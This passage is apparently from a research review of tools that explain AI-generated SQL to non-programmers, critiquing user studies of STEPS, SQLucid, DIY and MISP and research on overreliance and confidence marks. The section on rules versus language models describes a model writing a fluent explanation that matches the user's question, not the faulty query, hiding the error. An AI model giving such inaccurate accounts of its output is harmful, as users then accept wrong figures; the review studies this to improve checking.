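The type of error also limited what the aids could do. Ning and colleagues classified the errors of four models on 2,288 Spider questions. The most accurate, DIN-SQL, which uses GPT-4, got 304 wrong. Of these, 42% had an error in the WHERE clause, 31% in SELECT, 20% in a join, 10% in GROUP BY and 8% in the use of DISTINCT. (A query can have several errors.) Changing a single word would have repaired 19% of the wrong queries.

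DIY's menus suit those one-word repairs, but they can't add or remove a clause or keyword, which 33% of the wrong queries needed. For the other three models, which seem to have produced the queries participants received, the share ranged from 25% to 41%. Participants had to make these repairs by hand, and several found this frustrating.

One Spider question, "How many games are played for all students?", resembles the Leeds question. The database has a column with the number of games each student played, and the correct query adds it up. All four models instead counted rows of another table, so comparing their answers would not have revealed a disagreement about whether to add or count. Shared failures were not unusual, since at least one other model also failed on 92% of the queries that DIN-SQL got wrong.

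It is unclear how well people repaired errors like this because the paper gives two conflicting sets of success rates by type of error. For GROUP BY errors, one table gives 30%, the lowest rate for any clause, and the other gives 55%, among the highest. Ning and colleagues conclude from the second that people handled GROUP BY errors well. They also report that people found it easier to repair an error in one spot, such as a wrong value, than one that involves several tables. This finding is more plausible and agrees with the interviews.

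### Repairing queries without touching the SQL

The STEPS and SQLucid studies had the same design. Each participant used MISP, DIY and the researchers' own tool, with ten minutes and eight tasks for each tool, two from each of Spider's four difficulty levels. Participants read a description of the task, typed a question, checked the generated query and corrected it if necessary. They could look at the SQL but not edit it.

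With this restriction, participants could fix only what the tool's repair features allowed. In the STEPS study, 11 of the 24 participants said that DIY's menus limited the changes they could make, and 12 said that MISP's questions were an inefficient way to give feedback. Participants in the earlier study who got stuck in the same way could turn to the SQL.

The restriction also affected people who knew SQL. Tian and colleagues report that SQL skill made no significant difference to how many tasks participants got right with SQLucid (*p* = 0.88), and conclude that the tool narrows the gap between experts and everyone else. But there were only five experts, and they were not allowed to use their main skill. Neither study compared its tool with plain SQL editing, so STEPS and SQLucid might not beat it for people who can write SQL.

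For the manager, though, the results are encouraging. These are the mean numbers of tasks, out of eight, that SQLucid's participants got right:

| SQL experience | MISP | DIY | SQLucid |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (15 people) | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.4 |
| Basic (10 people) | 1.4 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Fluent (5 people) | 2.2 | 3.8 | 5.9 |

SQLucid's advantage was largest on the hardest queries. Of the two extra-hard tasks, participants got an average of 1.14 right with SQLucid, 0.35 with DIY and 0.12 with MISP.

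### Right queries in the mix

Someone who accepted every query would have scored 0% in the first study, because all the queries were wrong. In the SQLucid study, the model's first query was right in 48% of the tasks with SQLucid or DIY and 51% of those with MISP. The 56% for MISP is therefore only 5 points above what accepting every first query would have scored.

This makes it possible to estimate how often people repaired a wrong query. If *a* is the share of first queries that are right and *r* the share of wrong ones that the user repairs, the final accuracy is

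*a* + (1 − *a*)*r*.

For SQLucid, 0.48 + 0.52*r* = 0.85, so the repair rate *r* is about 71%. The same calculation gives about 37% for DIY and 10% for MISP. This calculation assumes that nobody broke a correct query and that the finished tasks had the same mix of right and wrong first queries as the unfinished ones. People probably finished more of the tasks that began with a correct query, so the true repair rates are likely to be lower, especially for MISP, where people finished only three of eight tasks.

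On this estimate, DIY users repaired 37% of wrong queries when they could not edit the SQL, compared with 56% in the earlier study, where they could. Other differences also contribute to the gap, since the SQLucid study included extra-hard queries and allowed only 75 seconds per task, while the earlier one allowed about two minutes. The two results for DIY are still compatible, because it may add little for people who can edit SQL and leave people who can't with many errors they can't fix.

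Counting tasks gives another view of the same results. Here is how the eight tasks turned out on average, next to an imaginary user who accepts every first query:

| | Right | Wrong but declared finished | Not finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts everything | 3.8 | 4.2 | 0 |
| MISP | 1.6 | 1.4 | 5.0 |
| DIY | 3.5 | 1.9 | 2.6 |
| SQLucid | 5.6 | 1.0 | 1.4 |

DIY's users got slightly fewer tasks right than the imaginary user but handed in less than half as many wrong answers. SQLucid's users did better on both counts. However, the model was right about half the time, much less often than the best current systems on Spider. With a model that is right 85% of the time, users would have far fewer errors to repair, and the tools would probably differ less in accuracy.

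### The rival tools

Narechania and colleagues did not release DIY's code or report a success rate, so every accuracy figure for DIY comes from a reconstruction. Ning and colleagues rebuilt DIY from the published description, and the SQLucid study reused their version with a new interface. The STEPS study also used a reconstruction. The researchers used MISP's original code but built their own interfaces for it.

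To make the comparison fairer, the researchers gave all the tools the same visual style. In the SQLucid study, they also replaced the older models in MISP and DIY with the one that SQLucid used. But MISP shows users SQL with no explanation and asks whether it is right, and half the participants had never used SQL. MISP is therefore a weak baseline for these participants, and outperforming it is little evidence that steps help.

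DIY is the more informative comparison because it also explains the query in steps. The most obvious difference is that STEPS and SQLucid let people rewrite a step, so much of their advantage over DIY probably comes from being able to repair the query. Some of it may come from understanding the query better, because the wording of the steps and the sample database also differ.

The researchers' tools had smaller advantages too. In the STEPS study, the tutorial video lasted six minutes for STEPS, three for MISP and two for DIY, because STEPS had more features. Participants could probably also guess which tool the researchers had made. All 24 ranked STEPS the most usable, and all 30 in the later study said they would choose SQLucid for their own work.

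### One sample or two

The STEPS and SQLucid results are suspiciously alike, so they may not be independent confirmations of the same finding. In both studies, participants finished an average of 3.0 tasks with MISP and 5.4 with DIY. The averages for the researchers' own tools were 6.7 for STEPS and 6.6 for SQLucid. In both studies, sessions lasted 79 minutes on average and participants received a $25 gift card.

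Both papers also quote a participant called P12 who thought it was "nice to see the generated SQL code" and believed they could learn SQL with the tool. The wording differs slightly, and each paper applies the remark to its own tool, STEPS or SQLucid.

The make-up of the two groups would also fit an overlap. The STEPS study had ten people who had never used SQL, ten with basic knowledge and four fluent users. The SQLucid study had fifteen, ten and five, which would match the same group plus six more people. However, the STEPS study drew its tasks from a pool of 24 and the SQLucid study from a pool of 48. Similar people doing similar tasks could also produce similar averages, though agreement this close would be unusual.

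Neither paper says whether the samples overlap. Until the researchers clarify this, it is safer to treat the two studies as one result from one research group.

SQLucid adds highlighting and intermediate results to STEPS, but its users finished no more tasks than STEPS users and were no more accurate. If the studies are separate, this would suggest that the additions don't help, which contradicts SQLucid's own test of them.

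### What highlighting and intermediate results added

That test was an ablation, an experiment in which researchers remove parts of a system to see what each contributes. Eight people used four versions of SQLucid, with eight tasks for each. Four of them had never used SQL, two knew the basics and two were fluent. The last three columns in this table are rough totals for all eight people, worked out from the reported averages:

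| Version | Tasks finished (of 8) | Accuracy | Total finished | Total right | Total wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written steps only | 4.9 | 81.6% | 39 | 32 | 7 |
| With highlighting | 5.5 | 83.1% | 44 | 37 | 7 |
| With intermediate results | 5.9 | 83.5% | 47 | 39 | 8 |
| With both | 6.4 | 84.3% | 51 | 43 | 8 |

The gap in accuracy between the simplest version and the full one is 2.7 percentage points, or about one task out of 39 finished and 1.4 out of 51. One more mistake with the full version would have closed most of the gap. Tian and colleagues describe the differences as statistically significant, apparently including accuracy, but the standard deviations between participants were 8 to 16 points, so the accuracy figures deserve little weight.

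The gain in speed is more convincing. People finished about 30% more tasks with the full version (*p* = 0.02 across the four versions) and got about eleven more right in total, but they handed in as many wrong answers as before. The highlighting and intermediate results helped people get through more queries in ten minutes, but there was no sign that they made people better at catching errors.

I-Rex and Berant and colleagues' highlighted cells also saved time without measurably improving accuracy. A busy manager would still welcome the saving, since she may check more queries if each takes less effort.

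Users of SQLucid's plain version, which had only the editable written steps, reached 81.6% accuracy, compared with 67% for DIY users in the main study, so the editable text seems to account for most of SQLucid's accuracy. But users of the plain version finished only 4.9 tasks and got about 4.0 right, while DIY users finished 5.4 and got 3.5 right. These figures make the advantage of editable text over DIY look smaller, though the comparison is loose because the groups were different people. STEPS users finished 6.7 tasks with what should have been a very similar display, which is hard to reconcile with the plain version's 4.9 unless the STEPS study used a better interface.

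### Finding an error and fixing it

Ning and colleagues asked participants separately about finding and fixing errors. Most thought DIY helped them identify the incorrect part of a query, but half thought it was not useful for repairing it. Of the 26 participants, 16 were negative about MISP's help in finding errors and 18 about its help in repairing them.

The interviews suggest why the steps helped. Two participants said the short sentences made a long query easier to understand or its problems easier to spot. Another noticed an error when a step returned an empty result. When repairing queries, participants were limited by the menus and had little help in checking their own changes. One said they did not trust their own edits or the ones DIY suggested.

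These are opinions, and the study could not measure how well people detect errors. Every query was wrong, so participants could learn to assume there was always something to fix. Ning and colleagues also dropped the queries that people left unchanged, which made up less than 10% of the data. Some people may have skipped a query because it was too hard, but others may have thought it was right, and a study of detection should count those missed errors.

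The STEPS and SQLucid studies did include mistakes of this sort. The query was still wrong in 15% of the tasks that SQLucid's users declared complete, compared with 33% for DIY and 44% for MISP. But the published figures do not separate people who never noticed an error from people who noticed it and failed to fix it. None of the three papers gives a hit rate or a false-alarm rate.

Tian and colleagues argue that a missing step is easy to notice. In their example, someone wants students' average grades for each year, but the query lacks the step that groups students by year. The user can see the error in the result, which is one number instead of one per year. The Leeds query returns a single number whether or not it groups the orders, so the manager could not notice a missing grouping step this way.

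One of SQLucid's published example tasks is much closer to the Leeds question. The task is to find the battles "that led to more than 10 people killed in total", and the correct query adds up the deaths for each battle. But the words "in total" are a clue to look for a sum, and "spent more than £100" has no such clue.

Seven of the 30 SQLucid participants wanted a confidence score for each step, so that they would know which ones to check. A small study in *Qr-Hint* (2024), which presents a tool that gives students hints about wrong SQL, offers some support for showing people where to look. Students received a question, the layout of the database and a wrong query, and had to explain what was wrong. On the first two problems, those who saw the tool's hints were better at identifying at least one error than those who saw none, though the first problem compared seven students with eight. The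 students also knew that the query was wrong, and the hints directed them to the errors, which a list of steps does not do.

### When the user can read the SQL

People who know SQL also let errors through. *Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* reports an experiment with 20 professionals and graduate students who could read SQL. Ten wrote their own queries, and ten used a commercial tool in which GPT-4o wrote SQL that they could edit.

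| | Own SQL | Tool with GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Correct answers | 64% | 46% |
| Correct answers per hour | 4.2 | 4.6 |

The tool's users took 31% less time per query. The difference in accuracy could be chance (*p* = 0.08), and it shrinks to 14 points if one session in which the tool kept timing out is excluded. The questions came from BIRD, whose answer key contains many errors, though both groups were graded against the same key. Most of the wrong answers gave no visible sign of failure. So being able to read SQL, which the manager cannot do, does not guarantee catching a wrong query.

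The same paper suggests that Ning and colleagues found no benefit because their set of errors was difficult and participants lacked help in validating repairs. Ning and colleagues also give the difficulty of the queries as their main explanation, since earlier tests of these tools had used simpler errors. But the STEPS and SQLucid studies also took their tasks from Spider and included its hardest questions, so difficulty alone cannot explain the conflicting results.

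Sullivan and Cao (2026), in *How Do People Debug Complex SQL Queries With LLMs?*, watched 16 people with varying SQL skills debug complex queries with and without a language model. In initial tests, the researchers found that the models could already debug SQL. The participants trusted the model but differed widely in how much of the work they gave it. Some deliberately withheld information so that it would act only as a teaching assistant or a sounding board.

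The study did not compare displays. But if a current model can repair a query once someone describes the fault, the conversational approach that frustrated MISP's users may now work much better, and STEPS's advantage in repair may shrink. The manager would then only have to notice that something is wrong, which these experiments measured least well.

### Steps against a single sentence

None of these studies compared steps with a paraphrase. Their control conditions were raw SQL, MISP's questions and DIY, which also has steps. The ablation kept SQLucid's steps in every condition and varied only other features. A short search of the literature found no direct test elsewhere, though one may exist.

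The studies therefore don't show whether a non-programmer finds more errors with steps than with one precise sentence. SQLucid's 85% result shows that people who don't know SQL can read steps and use them to correct queries. But a precise sentence might have helped them notice the errors just as well, with the steps needed only for the repair.

A direct test would show each person a mixture of right and wrong queries, with either steps or an equally precise paraphrase, and record which ones they rejected. It would need to be larger than any of the studies here. If people caught 60% of wrong queries with a paraphrase and 75% with steps, researchers would need about 150 judgements of wrong queries for each display to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level. SQLucid's 30 participants finished about 200 tasks with their main tool, and only about half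 of those began with a wrong query. Measuring false alarms would require a similar number of right queries, and the test would need more people if a few careless participants made many of the mistakes.

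## Whether explanations are accurate and whether users trust them too much

An explanation helps a manager check a query only if it describes the query that will run. If it describes her request instead, it can lead her to accept a wrong query. Even an accurate explanation may do harm if its clear presentation makes her more confident in every answer, including the wrong ones.

### Fixed rules and language models

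Rule-based explanations depend only on the code. Tian and colleagues claim that the rules behind SQLucid guarantee a "deterministic and accurate" translation of each query, whereas a language model may invent steps that make no sense. They didn't test either claim. A deterministic translation always produces the same text for the same query, but that text can be wrong every time. Von Däniken's rules produced "before 1984" for two different conditions, and the published rules of STEPS have no phrase for a LEFT JOIN. Once someone finds a fault like this, one correction fixes it for every later query. A language model's mistakes are much harder to find and remove because they may appear in one explanation and not in the next.

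Rules also limit a tool to explaining constructs that someone has written phrases for, and the explanations are often stilted. A language model can describe any SQL dialect or programming language, usually in better English, but nothing guarantees that its description matches the code.

The faulty Leeds query, which counts orders over £100, shows the difference. The second column follows STEPS's rules, and the last two are examples of what a language model might write:

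| Part of the query | Fixed rules | Model describes the query | Model describes the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| `orders.amount > 100` | Keep the records where the amount of orders is greater than 100. | Keep the orders over £100. | Keep the customers who spent over £100. |
| `COUNT(*)` | Return the number of records. | Count these orders. | Count these customers. |

The explanation in the last column is the most fluent, but it is false. A model that sees the question can easily write this, because the question already summarizes what the query was supposed to do. The SQL contains only the number 100, so the model must have taken the pound sign from the question or from notes on the database. Seeing the question helps the model write a more readable explanation, but it can also lead the model to write "customers" where the query has orders.

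Hiding the question from the model that writes the explanation would help but would not remove the problem. A model given tables of customers and orders may still infer a sensible purpose and write "customers who spent over £100".

### How often models misdescribe code

A short search found no study from 2025 or 2026 that measures how often current models misdescribe SQL or other code, so the available evidence is indirect. Virk and Liu had to correct model-written descriptions by hand where these did not match the analysis, but this doesn't show how often mismatches happen. In Zhang and colleagues' whole-query check, GPT-5.6 Sol restated each query as a question and compared it with the original question. The check missed most of the wrong queries. Either many of the restatements were too loose or the model was too lenient in comparing them, and the figures don't show which.

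A single accuracy figure could also mislead. A tool that "explained" every query by repeating the user's question would be accurate whenever the query was right. With a text-to-SQL model that is right 80% of the time, the tool would score 80% and never expose an error. The useful figure is the share of *wrong* queries that a tool explains accurately, tested both with and without showing it the user's question.

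The same search found no tested method that combines rules with a model. Such a method could use rules to write an exact description of the query and a language model to reword it. A second model could turn the reworded text back into SQL without access to the user's question, and software could run the original and new queries on a few rows. If the reworded text were "Count the Leeds customers who spent over £100 in 2025", the second model would probably write a query that adds up each customer's orders and returns 2 on the eight rows from the first example. The faulty query returns 3, and the mismatch would show that the text does not describe it. This check would fail if the second model misread the text in the same way as the model that wrote the faulty query misread the question.

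Tian and colleagues suggest that a model such as GPT-4 could replace the rules in their system, but they did not test this. The change would give up the guarantee they claim for the rules.

Even an accurate explanation can fail to reveal a mistake. Of the 100 tasks that SQLucid's lead researcher worked through alone, five failed because of a misunderstanding. In one, the task concerned French citizens and the query looked for people whose citizenship was "French", but the database recorded it as "France". An accurate explanation would have repeated the word "French" from the task, so a user could have found the mistake only by looking at the data.

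### What SQLucid's confidence ratings measured

After using each tool in the main SQLucid study, participants rated their confidence in the generated queries from 1 to 7. The table sets the averages beside the share of finished answers that were wrong:

| Tool | Mean confidence (of 7) | Finished answers that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| MISP | 3.79 | 44% |
| DIY | 5.29 | 33% |
| SQLucid | 6.42 | 15% |

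Tian and colleagues did not ask participants how accurate they thought their answers were, and used their confidence ratings as a stand-in. The ratings are somewhat informative, because participants were most confident with the tool that gave them the most right answers. Someone choosing among these tools by confidence would have picked the best one.

A manager looking at one answer has a different problem. She needs to be less confident when that answer is wrong, and an average can't show whether people were. Suppose that users rated each answer separately, and that 85% of the answers were right. All three of these patterns would give an average of about 6.4:

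| Pattern | Mean rating of right answers | Mean rating of wrong answers |
|---|---|---|
| Users doubt their wrong answers | 7.0 | 3.1 |
| Users can't tell the difference | 6.4 | 6.4 |
| Users are surest when they are wrong | 6.3 | 7.0 |

Users could catch most of their errors by checking the few answers they felt least sure of, but only if they tend to be less sure when they are wrong. The SQLucid study can't show whether its participants were, because they rated their confidence in a survey at the end of each session, not after each answer.

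The ratings can't be meaningfully converted to percentages, because nobody told participants that a 6 meant "right five times in six". On a scale where 1 means 0% and 7 means 100%, SQLucid's 6.42 becomes 90%, but the similarity between that figure and its 85% accuracy means nothing.

In the ablation, adding highlighting and intermediate results significantly raised participants' confidence but barely changed their accuracy. One participant wrote that intermediate results "give me confidence about the final outcome". This is what one would expect if the features increased trust without making it more justified.

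A more favourable reading is that some of the added confidence may have replaced needless doubt. Most answers in the ablation were right even in the version with plain text only, yet another participant said of that version that an answer might be correct but that they questioned their own understanding and did not trust it. Ratings for each answer would have settled this and would have been easy to collect.

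### When checking costs more than accepting

Researchers usually measure overreliance as the share of wrong outputs that a person accepts, which is one minus the hit rate. SQLucid's 15% is instead the share of wrong answers among all the answers people finished, and it leaves out the tasks they skipped or had no time for.

Many experiments have found that explanations do not reduce overreliance. One theory is that people trust an answer more when it comes with an explanation. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues argue instead that people weigh the effort of checking against the benefit of being right (*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, 2022). If checking the explanation takes as much effort as doing the task, many people will accept the answer without checking it. Explanations should therefore help when they make checking much easier.

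A rough formula shows what this means for the manager. Let *q* be the chance that the query is wrong, *h* her hit rate, *L* the time that a wrong figure would cost her, and *c* the time it takes to check. Leaving false alarms aside, checking is worth her time when

*q* × *h* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose a user would lose 30 minutes to a wrong figure and catches 60% of errors by checking. If the model is right 80% of the time, checking is worth up to 3.6 minutes of her time. At 95%, it is worth only 54 seconds, so skipping a long list of steps is reasonable.

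The researchers tested their account in five experiments with 731 people recruited online. In each, participants had to find which of four exits led out of a maze, with a suggestion from a simulated AI that was right 80% of the time. The explanation was the path to the suggested exit. If the suggestion was wrong, the path went through a wall. In four of the experiments, the researchers measured overreliance:

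| Change | Effect on overreliance |
|---|---|
| Highlight the path in a small or medium maze | no clear change |
| Highlight the path in a large maze | fell |
| Give the path as written directions ("left, up, right...") | no better than the suggestion alone |
| In a large maze, also colour the path blue after it crosses a wall | fell to 0% |
| Raise the bonus for each right answer from $0.01 to $0.50 | fell |

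The 0% comes from an exploratory test with only 15 people. In the remaining experiment, participants put a higher money value on explanations that were easier to follow or were for harder mazes. Together, these results are good evidence that people respond to how much effort checking takes.

Anyone can see that a path through a maze wall is wrong, but the Leeds condition `amount > 100` breaks no database rule and is wrong only because the manager meant something else. The blue colouring also required software that could locate the mistake, and a text-to-SQL system that could do this could fix the query itself.

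The maze explanations were also all accurate, in the sense that a bad suggestion always came with a visibly bad path. A model-written explanation that describes the user's question instead of the generated query can hide an error in the query. Making such an explanation easier to read would only make users more likely to accept a wrong answer.

The failure of the written directions suggests that written steps could fail for the same reason. Participants had to match each word to a place in the maze, which was hardly less work than solving it. Readers of STEPS do similar work when they have to find a column it mentions among many tables, and SQLucid removes some of that work by linking words to columns. By the cost-benefit account, the links should have reduced wrong answers as well as time, but in the ablation they didn't. However, a test with eight people could easily miss such an effect.

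### Explanations and evidence in 2026

Newer work with language models has not settled the argument. *Justified or Just Convincing?*, a 2026 paper on whether models' justifications help people tell right answers from wrong ones, lists several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often whether or not it was right. Some researchers have tried to make people think harder, for instance by making them wait before they see the explanation. According to the maze researchers' review, people then rejected more wrong answers but also more right ones, so the hit rate and the false-alarm rate both rose.

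Showing people the underlying evidence seems to work better than showing them a model's explanation. In *To Believe or Not To Believe* (2026), participants checked answers that an AI had drawn from documents, some of them wrong. They were given either the full document, passages picked out by a search tool, or a language model's explanation of whether the document supported the answer. People with the passages were about as accurate as those with the full document and worked faster. The model's explanations also saved time, but people relied on them too much and were less accurate. Long answers made this worse.

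In a fact-checking study in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), explanations did not increase overreliance compared with no explanation. This seems to contradict the previous study's finding, but the fact-checking participants could also consult evidence, and they often used it to spot explanations that were persuasive but misleading. People who said they relied less on the AI used the evidence more, and people who said they relied more on it used the explanations more. The two studies are compatible if explanations cause less overreliance when people have something to compare them with.

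For a query, a set of rows is the closest thing to a source passage. A manager who reads "customers who spent over £100" and then sees Ann listed twice has a reason to doubt that explanation. However, neither study involved code, and a passage that contains the answer is easier to use than a few rows that may not include a customer like Ann.

### What people who could read the SQL noticed

*Natural Language Interfaces for Databases* offers a rare look at how confidence relates to correctness answer by answer. Besides grading the work of its 20 SQL-literate participants, the researchers recorded them thinking aloud. Eleven recordings were clear enough to use, four from people with the GPT-4o tool and seven from people who wrote their own SQL. The researchers then compared participants' remarks during each task with whether the final answer was right:

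| Share of answers that were right | Tool with GPT-4o | Own SQL |
|---|---|---|
| After a positive remark | 57% | 65% |
| Without one | 38% | 67% |
| After a sign of confusion | 31% | 57% |
| Without one | 67% | 88% |

Positive remarks were a poor guide to correctness. The 19-point difference among the tool's users could easily be chance (*p* = 0.43), and there was almost no difference among the others. Some remarks, such as "looks good", were about a single step and were not a final verdict. Confusion was a better signal in both groups, although there were too few people to be sure. This suggests that people may be better at noticing that they are lost than that they are right.

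People who read the SQL still missed simple errors. When asked how many authors are named Adam, four of the ten people using the tool submitted a query that looked for "Adam" anywhere in the name. The query counted names such as Douglas Adams and returned 39 instead of 21. A list of the 39 names would have revealed the error even to someone who knew no SQL.

Careless acceptance doesn't seem to explain most of the wrong answers. People with the tool spent an average of 456 seconds on wrong answers and 374 seconds on right ones, which suggests they got stuck. However, they received a flat $100 whatever their accuracy, so they had less reason to be careful than someone preparing a budget.

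Anyone citing this study on trust should use the revised version. The first version, from 2025, also reported ratings of trust and workload, but the researchers withdrew those results because they could find no questionnaire data behind them. When they regraded the answers, the accuracy result also reversed, and the people who wrote their own SQL were more accurate.

The results may not carry over to non-programmers. The participants checked the tool's work by reading the SQL, which the manager can't do, so she might accept even more wrong answers. The researchers call giving such a tool to people who can't read SQL "a different bet" and suggest starting with staff who can. But the manager knows her own customers and what she meant to ask, while the participants worked with unfamiliar public databases on questions someone else had written. The researchers propose putting errors into queries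 and counting how many each kind of user catches, which would show whether knowing the data and the question matters more than being able to read SQL.

### Confidence marks on each step

Average confidence is a poor guide to any one answer, so it makes sense that some of SQLucid's participants wanted a confidence score beside each step. One hoped it would show "if I need to check or debug something". The cost-benefit account supports the idea, because reading one doubtful step takes less effort than reading six, but the scores help only if the low ones fall on the steps most likely to be wrong.

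The obvious source for a score is the language model itself, which writes text in fragments called tokens and assigns each one a probability. But a low probability can simply mean that there were many good options. The correct Leeds query names its inner result `big_spenders`, and dozens of other names would have worked as well. The model might have given this one a low probability, and marking it would draw the manager's attention to a harmless label.

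Probabilities can also miss a doubtful token when it follows naturally from an earlier unlikely one, as *R-U-SURE?* (2023) points out. For example, once a model has put `orders.amount` in the WHERE clause, "> 100" is almost certain to come next. Its high probability would make it look reliable, although the whole condition is in the wrong place.

Vasconcelos, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough*, compared two kinds of highlighting in a study of 30 programmers. Each programmer had up to ten minutes to fix each of three faulty Python programs written by Codex. One condition highlighted tokens with a low probability, and another highlighted the tokens that a programmer would be most likely to change.

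| | No highlights | Low-probability tokens | Tokens likely to need editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean time (minutes) | 9.28 | 9.58 | 8.61 |
| Tests passed | 38% | 30% | 50% |
| Highlighted tokens that participants kept | | 74% | 35% |

Highlighting low-probability tokens gave no benefit on any measure. People worked faster and made more targeted changes when the highlights marked likely edits instead. The differences in tests passed could be due to chance (*p* = 0.145).

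The better highlights came from nine other programmers who had repaired the same programs before the experiment, six on each program. The interface highlighted whatever at least four of the six had changed. The highlights were therefore close to an answer key, which no tool would have for a new query. Following them could still leave an error. In one program they marked only a stray zero. With the zero deleted, the program passed every test participants could run but still failed on one unusual input those tests did not cover. A user who trusted the highlights would probably have stopped after deleting the zero.

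Software could use better signals to find likely errors in SQL. *SQLens* (2025) combines evidence from the database, which is good at exposing wrong values and faulty structure, with a language model's assessment of the question and query, which is better at catching logic errors. Disagreement among several candidate queries is another possible signal. No user study yet shows whether marks based on either approach would help non-programmers.

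The amount of text each uncertainty mark covers also affects how people check answers. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (2026), people answered questions with a language model's help and could check its answers through links or their own searches. The model's uncertainty appeared on single tokens, on relations between things in the answer, or on the answer as a whole. With one mark for the whole answer, people did less outside checking when the answer was right than when it was wrong, which is what a good mark should encourage. Marks on relations seem to have made people less inclined to check, and one participant saw no need to because the tool had summarised the key information. Marks on each step of a query are more like marks on relations than a mark on the whole answer, so they could also discourage checking, though the study's questions were about general facts, which are very different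 from SQL.

Marks on steps also can't flag a missing step. All three lines of the faulty Leeds query's explanation could receive high scores, because the model may have high confidence in its tables, filters and count. If the display always included a line for grouping, even an empty one, the software would at least have a place to put a warning.
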